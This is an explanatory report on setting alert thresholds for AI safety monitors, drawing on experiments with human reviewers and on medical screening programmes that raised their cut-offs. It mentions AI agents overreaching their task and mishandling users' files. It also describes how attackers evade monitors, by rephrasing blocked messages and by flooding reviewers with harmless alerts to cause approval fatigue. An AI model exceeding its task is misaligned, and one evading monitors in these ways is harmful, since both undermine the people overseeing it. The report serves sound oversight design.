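Real attackers adapt when they are caught, which a fixed test set doesn't capture. How much they can learn depends on what the monitor does with its alerts. 凤凰网 reports that when self-assessment blocked conversations in real time, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers could see which message had triggered the block and keep rephrasing it until a version worked.

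Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background. Every night the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several serious flags in one day to the safety team. Attackers get no immediate sign that they have been flagged.

Grouping can also greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose an account has 20 conversations a day and the company investigates after three flags. If all 20 are harmless and each has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the account will reach three flags on about one day in 1,000. If ten are harmful and the monitor has a 78% chance of catching each, the account will almost certainly reach three. These figures assume that flags are independent, which may not hold. A security firm whose ordinary work resembles hacking might trigger the monitor every day, and its many false flags would look like strong evidence of harm.

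## Experiments on people who review alarms

Most of the calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every dangerous action that reaches them. Real reviewers miss some, and the monitor's threshold affects how many, because it determines how many alerts they see and what share of those are dangerous. In the worked example, that share is 0.7% on an ordinary day. During the surge, it is 6.2% if the threshold stays at 2.27 and 1.4% if the company lowers the threshold to 1.50.

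Reviewers also have their own thresholds for how bad an alert must look before they call it dangerous. Experiments show that these thresholds shift when dangerous cases become rarer or more common.

### How often people miss rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It occurs even when people can look at each image for as long as they like.

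People may miss extremely rare targets much more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-search game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Perhaps some of the rarest items were also harder to see. The result may still matter for AI monitors, because their alerts may cover several kinds of danger, each rarer than the total.

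How often targets appear affects trained people too. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of images, and banned objects were common only in the fourth. The screeners spotted more of them in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where the objects were rare again.

The best evidence from real work comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones into the daily work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing a planted case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed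 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, even though most of those 7 were rated as difficult.

The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. The radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study, and a false positive there would not send a real woman for more tests. Evans and colleagues thought a cleaner comparison was impossible because radiologists would notice at once if half their ordinary patients had cancer.

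### Less willing or less able

Reviewers might miss rare targets because they become less willing to say "dangerous", or because they become less able to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones. Signal detection theory separates these two causes, just as it separates changing a monitor's threshold from improving the monitor. Willingness depends on the reviewer's own threshold, called the criterion, and a stricter criterion only moves the reviewer along the same ROC curve. The ability to tell cases apart is measured by the distance between the bell curves for dangerous and harmless cases, which is 3 standard deviations for the monitor in the worked example.

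The mammogram results are somewhat ambiguous on this point. The radiologists' false-positive rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. If their judgements followed bell curves of equal width, the curves for normal and cancer cases were about 1.8 standard deviations apart in the laboratory. If the radiologists had only become stricter about flagging cases in the clinic, where they missed 30% of cancers, their false-positive rate should have fallen to about 10%, or 5 of the 50 normal cases. They flagged 10, which hints that they also became somewhat worse at telling cancers from normal cases, but the numbers are small.

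*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's criterion became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets changed by 0.13, which is not reliably different from zero. The 1.8 figure is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Few of the experiments had targets on less than 1% of trials, which is how rare they are for a reviewer on an ordinary day in the example.

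Reviewers may also search less carefully. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people say "no target" faster and look at fewer objects in each image. Real targets are also rare among the alarms from a low-precision monitor, so such a monitor could well produce quicker, shallower reviews. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

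Lapses of attention can resemble a stricter criterion. Suppose an attentive reviewer recognises 90% of dangerous alerts and wrongly escalates 10% of harmless ones. If the reviewer dismisses a fifth of all alerts without really looking, those rates fall to 72% and 8%, which in signal detection terms makes the reviewer both stricter and less able. A company should find out whether its reviewers are too strict or inattentive, because a reminder of how serious misses are may help with strictness but will do little for someone who is exhausted.

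Evans and colleagues suggest that it is usually sensible to become stricter about rare events, but the rule for weighing costs shows why this can be wrong for a reviewer. On an ordinary day, harmless alerts outnumber dangerous ones by about 150 to 1. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should therefore escalate an alert only if what they see in it is at least 150 times more probable for a dangerous action than for a harmless one. But if a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a wrongful escalation, the threshold should be only 3 times (150 divided by 50), so reviewers who aim only for accuracy will be far too strict.

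### When people see more threats as threats become rarer

Other experiments found the opposite shift. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging in color from very purple to very blue. For one group, the share of dots from the blue half of that range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

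The same thing happened when the experimenters told students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked students to stay consistent and offered $10 to the five who did so best. Students also judged more of the ambiguous faces to be threats as threatening faces became rare, and rejected more of the ambiguous proposals for scientific studies as unethical proposals became rare. When blue dots became more common instead, students narrowed their idea of blue.

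Feedback seems to explain much of the conflict with the low-prevalence effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), the same people judged coloured dots with and without being told after each answer whether they were right. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, they became stricter about calling a dot blue with feedback and looser without it. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed in either case.

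Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they keep saying "no", and correct for it by saying "yes" more often. People with feedback can see that most of their mistakes are false alarms, so they say "yes" less often. Caruso and colleagues likewise found a larger shift towards strictness in search experiments that gave feedback after every trial. Without feedback, though, people in search tasks often don't become stricter, but they don't reliably widen their idea of the target either. In a 2022 experiment in which 803 people judged pictures of skin lesions, Wolfe found a reversal without feedback, but it was not statistically significant.

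Experience and knowledge of the base rate probably matter as well. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were common, while novices were more willing when fractures were rare. The radiologists got no immediate feedback on most of their readings at the hospital and still missed more cancers there, but they knew that cancer was rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* therefore limits the role of feedback to cases where people don't already know how common the target is.

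Reviewers of AI agents could therefore shift either way. Someone who soon learns that almost every alert was harmless will probably become stricter about what counts as harmful. Someone who judges whether an agent was "deceptive" and never gets a definite answer may start to call milder conduct deceptive as serious cases become rare.

A small change of this kind can badly distort the company's figures. Suppose the surge ends and true alerts fall from 767 to 77 a day, but reviewers start calling an extra 1% of the 11,600 false alarms dangerous. They would report 116 more cases a day, and measured precision would be 1.7% instead of 0.7%, so the company might keep its threshold low for a surge that is over. The opposite could happen at the start of a surge, when reviewers who see a lot of bad conduct begin to treat milder cases as normal. It would help the company detect either change if reviewers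 regularly re-judged a fixed set of old alerts mixed in with new ones.

### Bursts, planted alerts and second reviewers

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including pairing searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one remedy raised detection. It inserted bursts of frequent targets with feedback into long stretches of rare targets without feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, as expected if they mainly loosened searchers' criterion for reporting a target. In the worked example, each additional percentage point in reviewers' false-positive rate would add 116 wrongful escalations a day.

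Misleading feedback can have a similar effect. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too willing to report cancer. A company that did this would be deceiving the people it relies on for accurate reports, so it is hard to recommend.

A milder approach is to plant test items among the real ones, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* proposes. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted items did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image, which is a high standard to beat.

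Planting enough alerts to change what reviewers expect would also take up a lot of their time. To make 10% of alerts dangerous on an ordinary day, the company in the example would need to plant about 1,200, which would use a tenth of its team's review capacity. To make room, it would have to raise the monitor's threshold slightly and would lose about one real catch a day. If the planted alerts raised reviewers' recognition rate from 70% to 90%, the team would gain about 15 catches, so planting them could be well worth it. No experiment with monitor alerts has shown an improvement of that size.

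Measuring how well reviewers are doing takes far fewer planted alerts. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their method as a routine audit, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output for the same purpose. If reviewers recognise 35 of 50 planted alerts, their estimated recognition rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. The planted alerts have to resemble real ones, or the estimate will be too high.

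Having two people review each alert may catch more dangerous actions than having one person review twice as many alerts. Suppose each reviewer recognises 70% of true alerts and the team can do 12,000 reviews a day. With the threshold at 2.27 and one reviewer per alert, the team would recognise 54 of the 100 dangerous actions on an ordinary day. Raising the threshold to 2.52 would halve the number of alerts, so two people could review each one, and either could escalate it. The monitor would then flag 68 dangerous actions, and the team would recognise 62 of them if the reviewers make independent mistakes. The second reviewer won't help enough if both tend to miss the same cases, because a pair has to recognise at least 79% of true alerts to do better than one reviewer at the lower threshold.

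### People who oversee AI agents

There is less experimental evidence on people who supervise AI agents, and it is not encouraging. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people decided whether to allow an agent's actions, some of which went beyond its task. People approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw in permission prompts in the group with ordinary human approval, 46% in the group with an automatic mode, and 67% in the group whose members had written their own permission rules.

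The 67% is hard to compare with the other figures because the rules had already settled some actions without a prompt, and people may have been more inclined to allow those that remained. All three groups also faced the same set of overreaching actions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have approved fewer if such actions had been more common.

Reports from ordinary use suggest that many people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had switched on a mode that approves everything. In 31 reports, the prompt displayed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files. A better prompt could help in those cases without any change to the threshold.

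According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, identify "approval fatigue", the habit of approving prompts without scrutiny, as a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind expects attackers to induce it. An attacker could set off hundreds of harmless alerts before the one that matters, and a low threshold would make this easier.

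A company could test its own reviewers with the design in *Cry Wolf* (2020), which randomly assigned 51 people to two groups and had each person classify 50 security alerts. False alarms made up half of the alerts for one group and 86% for the other. The company would need to give each person many more alerts, because people in the 86% group saw only seven true alerts each, so a single miss lowered a person's detection rate by 14 percentage points. A short session also can't show how people perform after months of reviewing.

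### How reviewers can cancel the gain from a lower threshold

During the surge, lowering the threshold from 2.27 to 1.50 increases the number of dangerous actions the monitor flags from 767 to 933 a day. We assume that the company has enough reviewers for all the alerts. To illustrate the effect, we also assume that they recognise 90% of true alerts at the higher precision but only 70% at the lower one.

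| During the surge, per day | Threshold 2.27 | Threshold 1.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 12,400 | 67,700 |
| Precision | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Dangerous actions flagged | 767 | 933 |
| Share that reviewers recognise (assumed) | 90% | 70% |
| Dangerous actions recognised | 691 | 653 |

If reviewers had kept recognising 90% of true alerts, the lower threshold would have added 149 catches. Instead, the company catches 37 fewer than it did at the higher threshold, while its reviewers read more than five times as many alerts. The lower threshold catches more only if reviewers recognise at least 74% of true alerts. At 80%, it would add 56 catches, just over a third of the gain at 90%.

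*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of a reviewer who tires as alerts accumulate. In the model, sending more actions to the reviewer can make the system less safe. The scores came from real data, but the reviewer was simulated.

A drop of 20 percentage points may be too pessimistic for this case. The radiologists' detection rate was 18 points lower at a cancer share of 1% than at 50%, and Caruso and colleagues found that larger differences in prevalence go with larger shifts. But the baggage game results suggest that performance can fall steeply at the lowest prevalences, and none of these experiments also multiplied people's workload by five.

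The company could avoid some of the loss by putting the new alerts in a separate queue. One team would keep reviewing alerts that score 2.27 or more, where precision is still 6.2%, and would recognise 691 dangerous actions as before. Another team would review the 55,300 alerts that score between 1.50 and 2.27. Only 166 of these, about 0.3%, are dangerous, so this team would probably miss many of them. But even if it recognised only half, the two teams together would catch 774 dangerous actions, compared with 653 from a single mixed queue.

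## Medical screening programmes that moved their cut-offs

Medical screening programmes can have the same problem as a company with too many alerts. The programme scores each person and sends everyone at or above a cut-off for a more expensive test, which has limited staff and equipment. Programmes in Manila and the Netherlands raised their cut-offs after finding that too many people were testing positive. In 2020 a hospital in Michigan went further and switched off its alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Dutch case is especially useful because researchers later counted the cancers that the higher cut-off missed.

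### Tuberculosis screening in Manila

In 2022 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières began using an X-ray truck to look for tuberculosis in the neighbourhoods of Tondo, a poor and very crowded district of Manila with about 654,000 people. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project set its cut-off and then changed it twice.

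CAD4TB software scores each chest X-ray from 0 to 100, with higher scores for X-rays that look more like tuberculosis. People who scored at or above the cut-off gave a sputum sample, which a laboratory tested with Xpert, a molecular test for the tuberculosis bacterium. People with symptoms such as a long cough gave a sample whatever their score.

Before the software was introduced, radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people for testing, or 35%. The project ran the software on the same 641 X-rays and found that about the same share would be referred at a cut-off of about 27. It started slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases, and planned to raise the cut-off if necessary. Matching an existing workload is an easy way to choose a first threshold, because it requires no estimate of the base rate or the costs. It also copies whatever balance the radiologists struck between misses and false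 alarms.

The laboratory could handle 30 samples a day from people with high scores, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35% of those screened. In its first two weeks it referred 33 of 88 people, or 37.5%. With a cut-off of 28 it would have referred 29, or 33%, so the project raised the cut-off to 28.

With only 88 people, the 95% confidence interval for the referral rate runs from about 28% to 48%, so these two weeks alone couldn't show that the rate was above the limit. But the 641 earlier X-rays also implied a rate above 35% at a cut-off of 25, and the project had good reason not to wait. Many people in Tondo move often for work, and staff feared that patients would be gone before slow results came back. A cut-off that was too low could have detected more cases but led to fewer treatments, much as too many alerts can make reviewers miss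 more of the dangerous ones.

The project also bought two more testing machines and hired technicians to run them. In shadow-price terms, it was both using fewer review slots and paying for new ones.

### The second increase

Nearly eight months later, the software was referring 32.6% of people, which the laboratory could manage. This time the project asked whether the tests just above the cut-off were worth doing. Of 473 tests on people who scored 28 to 31, 7 (1.5%) were positive, compared with 3.5% of tests on people who scored 32 to 35. The project rightly based this decision on the precision of the lowest-scoring referrals rather than the 15% precision of all referrals.

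Carnimeo and colleagues calculated how many tests and cases each higher cut-off would have removed from the 2,218 tests and 340 cases found at 28 or above:

| Change in cut-off | Tests saved | Cases missed | Tests saved per missed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 to 32 | 402 | 7 | 57 |
| 32 to 40 | 561 | 19 | 30 |
| 40 to 50 | 401 | 23 | 17 |
| 50 to 60 | 215 | 39 | 5.5 |
| 28 to 60 in total | 1,579 | 88 | 18 |

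The project raised the cut-off to 32 in July 2023. The software's maker recommended 60, which would have missed 88 of the 340 cases, or 25.9%. The paper's discussion gives 15.5%, but that covers only the additional cases missed by going from 50 to 60. A cut-off of 60 would have saved an average of 18 tests per missed case, but the step from 50 to 60 would have saved fewer tests for each additional case missed.

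These figures imply a rough cost ratio, in which the project treated a missed case as between 29 and 56 times as bad as an unnecessary test. It moved the cut-off from 28 to 32, which avoided about 56 unnecessary tests for one more missed case. It did not go on to 40, which would have avoided about 29 for each further missed case. The upper figure is uncertain because it depends on only seven cases. A repeat with similar people could easily find three cases in that band, or fourteen.

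After the change, the project found tuberculosis in 4.2% of the people it screened, down from 4.9%. That is a fall of about 14%, much more than the 2% expected from the table. Chance could account for some of it. The share of people referred was also lower than expected from the earlier scores, at 24.7% instead of about 26.7%, so the people who came after July probably had healthier lungs on average. Comparing results before and after the change can't separate the effect of the new cut-off from a difference in who was screened. The test results by score are better evidence because they allow cut-offs to be compared on the same people.

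### Cases below the Manila cut-off

The estimate of seven missed cases is fairly good for scores of 28 to 31, because the project had tested nearly everyone in that band. It doesn't cover people who scored below 28, who gave a sample only if they had symptoms or a radiologist overruled the software. The total of 340 therefore omits most of the cases among them. This verification bias makes all the percentages of missed cases too low.

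It is hard to tell by how much. The project tested 53 people with scores of 24 to 27 and found one case, so cases also occur below 28. But these people were not a random sample, and one case is too few to estimate a rate. Xpert can also miss cases among the people it tests. Chen and colleagues describe a study of patients' household contacts in which a single routine Xpert test found only 7 of 23 cases.

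Verification bias may also explain an oddity in the Manila results. Carnimeo and colleagues report that the software detected 96% of cases at a cut-off of 28 and 97% at 32. A higher cut-off can't detect more of the same cases, but it can appear to if more of the missed cases are among people who don't get tested.

Another Philippine project has the same weakness. It used a different program, qXR, which scores X-rays from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues estimate that a cut-off of 0.5 would save 24.9% of molecular tests and miss 4.4% of cases, while a cut-off of 0.68 would save 41.9% and miss 10.0%. Saving the first 24.9% of tests would therefore miss fewer cases than saving the next 17.0%. The researchers call these figures "pseudo-estimates" because most people with low scores never had a molecular test.

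### Different products and different groups

A cut-off that works for one product may work poorly for another. Chen and colleagues cite a South African comparison of 12 commercial programs, which at a cut-off score of 0.5 detected from less than 50% to 89% of cases. So Manila's experience with the recommended cut-off of 60 is not surprising. An AI company that buys a monitor should expect to choose its own threshold too.

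The same cut-off can also produce very different false-alarm rates in different groups. In the South African comparison, qXR at 0.5 wrongly flagged about 13% of people who had never had tuberculosis and about 63% of those who had had it before, because old scars look like active disease. A higher cut-off for former patients would reduce their false alarms but could miss people whose disease had returned. Chen and colleagues suggest that comparing the X-ray with the patient's earlier ones may work better than moving the cut-off.

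Separate cut-offs for different groups don't always improve detection much. In a Ugandan data set, choosing cut-offs by age and sex raised the detection rate from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same false-positive rate. A programme would have to decide whether that gain justified more complicated rules.

### Bowel cancer screening in the Netherlands

The Dutch bowel cancer programme posts a stool test every two years to people aged 55 to 75. The test measures haemoglobin, a protein in blood, because cancers and large polyps in the bowel often bleed. The programme invites people at or above the cut-off to a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. It began in January 2014 with a cut-off of 15 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool, and raised it to 47 that July.

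*Real-time monitoring of results during first year of Dutch colorectal cancer screening* (Toes-Zoutendijk, van Leerdam and colleagues, 2017) compares the forecast from pilot studies with the results at each cut-off. Precision here is the share of people having a colonoscopy who had cancer or an advanced adenoma (a polyp with a higher risk of becoming cancer). The observed figures are adjusted for age, and the forecast number of false positives follows from the other forecasts.

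| | Forecast at 15 | Observed at 15 | Observed at 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tests that were positive | 6.4% | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| Precision | 51.6% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| False positives per 1,000 people tested | about 27 | 50 | 26 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 people tested | 4.5 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Advanced adenomas found per 1,000 people tested | 23.8 | 30.8 | 20.6 |

Participation was also higher than expected, at 71% instead of 60%. *CRC screening in the Netherlands; issues to consider* (Heijnen and Lansdorp-Vogelaar, 2014) reports that the number of colonoscopies needed in 2014 rose from 28,000 to 64,000. The country had no spare colonoscopy capacity and couldn't create much in a few months, so waiting times grew and the programme temporarily sent out fewer invitations.

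A higher base rate of cancer and adenomas than the pilots suggested would not by itself explain the extra positive tests, because it should have raised precision, and precision fell. False positives nearly doubled, while true positives rose by about 29%. The programme had started with older age groups, who have more cancer and adenomas, but the share of positive tests was still far too high after adjusting for age.

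A score shift is a better explanation. The national programme used a different brand of test from the pilots, and in a later trial both brands gave positive results more often than in the previous screening round. Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues think the manufacturers may have changed the fluid that preserves the samples. If less haemoglobin broke down in the post, the same amount of blood would give a higher reading. Raising the cut-off would then largely restore the planned balance, and most figures in the table did return almost to the forecast.

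### Choosing between a higher cut-off and fewer invitations

Dutch officials raised the cut-off to reduce the number of colonoscopies, but they could instead have postponed screening for some age groups. Heijnen and Lansdorp-Vogelaar used a model to estimate how many deaths from bowel cancer each option would fail to prevent.

Raising the cut-off to 47 would fail to prevent 15 deaths for each 1,000 colonoscopies saved. Postponing screening for 63-, 65- or 67-year-olds would fail to prevent 17 to 19, and postponing it for 75- or 76-year-olds would fail to prevent 45 to 48. The higher cut-off was therefore the most efficient single measure that saved enough colonoscopies. It would save about 34,000 in 2014 and fail to prevent about 500 deaths.

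As in Manila, the average makes the last part of the increase look better than it was. The model also covered a cut-off of about 34 micrograms, which would save 26,400 colonoscopies and fail to prevent 350 deaths. Raising the cut-off from there to 47 would save another 7,900 colonoscopies but fail to prevent about 150 more deaths. That is 19 deaths per 1,000 colonoscopies saved, which is no better than postponing invitations for one of the younger age groups. A smaller increase combined with some postponed invitations might have done about as well.

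Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues say that capacity was not the only reason for raising the cut-off, since the old one no longer gave the intended balance of benefits and harms. They were replying to people who think it is unethical to raise a cut-off after screening has begun, because a programme shouldn't start without enough capacity for follow-up. The cut-off should come down once there are enough colonoscopies if a shortage was the only reason for raising it, but it should stay up if the readings had shifted.

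The programme was still using a cut-off of 47 in 2017, according to a monitoring report from pns.nl (2019). That fits the second reason but doesn't rule out the first. Colonoscopies may still have been scarce, because the programme invited about two million people that year, compared with 742,000 in 2014.

### The cancers that the higher Dutch cut-off missed

Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues first estimated the misses by applying the new cut-off of 47 to results from the first half of the year. It would have produced 6,433 fewer positive tests, a reduction of 41%, but missed 132 of the 911 cancers found (14.5%) and 1,351 of the 4,319 advanced adenomas (31%). That is about 49 positive tests avoided for each missed cancer, but only about 4 for each missed cancer or advanced adenoma. The new cut-off therefore looks much less attractive to someone who considers finding adenomas an important benefit.

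This calculation includes only the cancers that the lower cut-off caught. To find others, researchers look for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative test and before the next screening round. *Considerations for Evaluating the Introduction of New Cancer Screening Technology* (Farber, Houssami and colleagues, 2022) explains that interval cancers are informative because most cause symptoms and so clearly matter to the patient, whereas screening also finds some growths that would never have caused harm. If a higher cut-off removed only harmless findings, the number of interval cancers should not rise.

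In the Netherlands, the rate of interval cancers rose after the screening programme raised its cut-off. *Incidence of Interval Colorectal Cancer After Negative Results* (Toes-Zoutendijk, Kooyker and colleagues, 2020) matched 485,000 people with negative tests to the national cancer registry. After adjusting for age, it found 9.5 interval cancers per 10,000 people at the lower cut-off and 13.8 at the higher one. The share of cancers detected fell from 90.5% to 82.9%. About 63% of the interval cancers with a known stage were already advanced at either cut-off.

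The programme tested one group in the first half of 2014 and the other in the second half, rather than assigning people to the two cut-offs at random, so some of the difference could have other causes. But the result is in the expected direction, and so is the estimate from the old results.

Two years later, the programme screened both groups again with the cut-off of 47. Kooyker, Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues (2020) counted cancers and advanced adenomas together in *The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program*. The first round found 43.3 per 1,000 people at the lower cut-off and 31.5 at the higher one, a gap of 11.8. Over both rounds, the totals were 52.6 and 45.6, so the gap narrowed by about 40%, to 7.0.

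For cancers alone, the first-round gap was 1.2 per 1,000 people. The second round made up about 0.7 per 1,000 of that gap, and the rise in interval cancers accounts for roughly another 0.4. These figures come from slightly different groups, but they suggest that most of the missed cancers were found within about two years, many at the next screening and others through symptoms.

People just below the new cut-off were at high risk. Among those with first-round readings of at least 15 but below 47, 12% had cancer or an advanced adenoma in the second round, compared with about 1.5% of everyone tested in that round. A programme could invite these people back sooner without lowering the cut-off for everyone. Similarly, the operator of an AI monitor could recheck accounts whose recent scores were just below the threshold.

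### When there are far fewer tests than patients

In the first months of Covid-19, many hospitals had to cut colonoscopies sharply. One way to decide who should have one first is to use a much higher stool-test cut-off. The Dutch interval-cancer researchers estimated the effect of such cut-offs by applying them to the 2014 results. Above 90 micrograms, the detection rate falls below 70%, and at 160 it is 52%. These estimates are for ordinary screening, and no programme in the study used cut-offs that high.

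Each further increase in the cut-off also avoids fewer colonoscopies. Above 80 micrograms, each increase of 10 reduces the share of positive tests by about 0.3 percentage points. By these figures, going from 90 to 160 would avoid roughly 16 positive tests for each additional missed cancer, compared with 49 for the original increase from 15 to 47. In a severe shortage, a hospital may still have no better choice than to raise the cut-off.

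Another way to save tests is to choose who gets screened. Bozorgmehr, Preussler and colleagues (2019), in *Using country of origin to inform targeted tuberculosis screening in asylum seekers*, studied a German state that screened all new arrivals. Between 2013 and 2015, the number of people screened each year tripled to 44,067. Tuberculosis also became rarer among arrivals, falling from 112 cases per 100,000 people between 2002 and 2012 to about 59 in 2015, so the state had to screen many more people to find each case.

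Bozorgmehr and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the state had screened only people from countries with more than 50 new tuberculosis cases a year per 100,000 inhabitants. It would have screened 57% fewer people and missed 21 of 97 cases, more than a fifth. About 3,200 people would have avoided screening for each missed case. This, too, is a calculation from past records, and the state did not actually exempt anyone.

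### Sepsis alarms in the first Covid-19 wave

Many American hospitals use software from Epic that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hospitals commonly set the alert threshold at a score of 5 or 6, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at a fixed cut-off of 6, with at most one alert per patient per day.

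Three weeks before the hospitals' first Covid-19 cases, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) triggered an alert each day. Three weeks after, 1,363 of 6,634 patients (21%) did. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

The percentage rose partly because the hospitals had fewer patients. They had cancelled planned operations, and patients who come in for those are usually less ill. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the percentage only from 9% to about 14%. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, or from patients whose scores were misleadingly high.

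Hospitals would have had reason to lower the cut-off if more patients had sepsis, but to raise it or improve the model if the scores were misleading. Wong and colleagues also note that hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could have been less useful for a Covid-19 patient. That would lower the value of catching a case and favour a higher cut-off. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their alert counts can't be used to determine which way the cut-off should have moved.

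Figures from another sepsis alarm suggest that the base rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The alarm in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* detected 62% of hospital stays with sepsis and wrongly flagged 12.4% of the others. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays, so there were about six false alerts for each true one. With those error rates, a higher base rate alone could double the share of stays flagged only if nearly a third of stays involved sepsis. This is a rough guide, since the hospitals and the way of counting alerts were different.

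### The hospital that switched its alarm off

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained there were too many. It had admitted its first Covid-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. Wong and colleagues cite a letter by Finlayson and colleagues (2021) for this episode. DH Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that the hospital's clinical AI committee decided on the pause, and that Covid-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

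Switching an alarm off is the same as setting its cut-off above every possible score. It removes every false alarm and every true one. The harm depends on how many of the true cases doctors and nurses would have noticed without the alarm.

Staff at Michigan may have caught most of the sepsis cases that the model would have flagged during the pause. DH Insights describes an earlier study of almost 40,000 hospital stays there, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and rarely found one that staff had not already noticed. Pausing such a weak alarm probably did little harm. However, the study used data from 2018 and 2019, and overworked staff in a pandemic might have noticed fewer cases themselves. Wong and colleagues do not report how many cases the hospital missed during the pause.

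A company considering switching off a noisy AI monitor should make the same comparison. A monitor with a 77% detection rate may add very little if other safeguards catch the same actions, while one with a 30% rate may be worth keeping if nothing else catches them.

### The cases compared

The table compares the changes. The row on a severe shortage shows what the Dutch estimates imply for a situation like that of early 2020.

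| Case | What changed | Cut-off | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manila, November 2022 | Referrals exceeded the laboratory's limit | Raised from 25 to 28 | Not measured | Not measured separately; referrals would fall from 33 to 29 in 88 people |
| Manila, July 2023 | Few tests just above the cut-off were positive | Raised from 28 to 32 | Up by about 7 in 340 known cases (estimate) | Down 21% (estimate) |
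| Other Philippine project | Comparison of two cut-offs | 0.5 compared with 0.68 | 4.4% compared with 10.0% of cases (estimate) | Not given; tests saved 24.9% compared with 41.9% (estimate) |
| Netherlands, 2014 | Higher readings and participation, too few colonoscopies | Raised from 15 to 47 | Up from 9.5% to 17.1% of cancers | Down 48% |
| Severe shortage of colonoscopies | Capacity falls sharply | Raised from 47 to 160 (estimate only) | Up from 17% to 48% of cancers | Down, but by less with each step |
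| Michigan, 2020 | Many more sepsis alerts | Alarm switched off | Not measured | Down to zero |

Every programme that changed its cut-off raised it or switched the alarm off, under pressure from problems that staff could see straight away, such as a full laboratory, long waits or constant alerts. Missed cases were much harder to see. Measuring them took years of cancer registrations in the Netherlands, and nobody has a full count for Manila or Michigan.

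### Where the comparison with AI monitors fails

Doctors often get another chance to catch a disease that a screening test misses. The Dutch programme found many of the missed cancers and adenomas two years later, and staff in Manila said people with untreated tuberculosis would probably develop lasting symptoms and come back. The delay can still do serious harm, as the advanced interval cancers show. But if a monitor lets an agent delete a database or publish a password, the next check may come too late. A cost ratio that seems reasonable for a screening programme could therefore be much too low for an AI monitor that has to prevent an irreversible action.

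The comparison works better for repeated misuse. Someone who uses a model for fraud every day gives the monitor many chances to catch them, so missing one conversation may not matter much.

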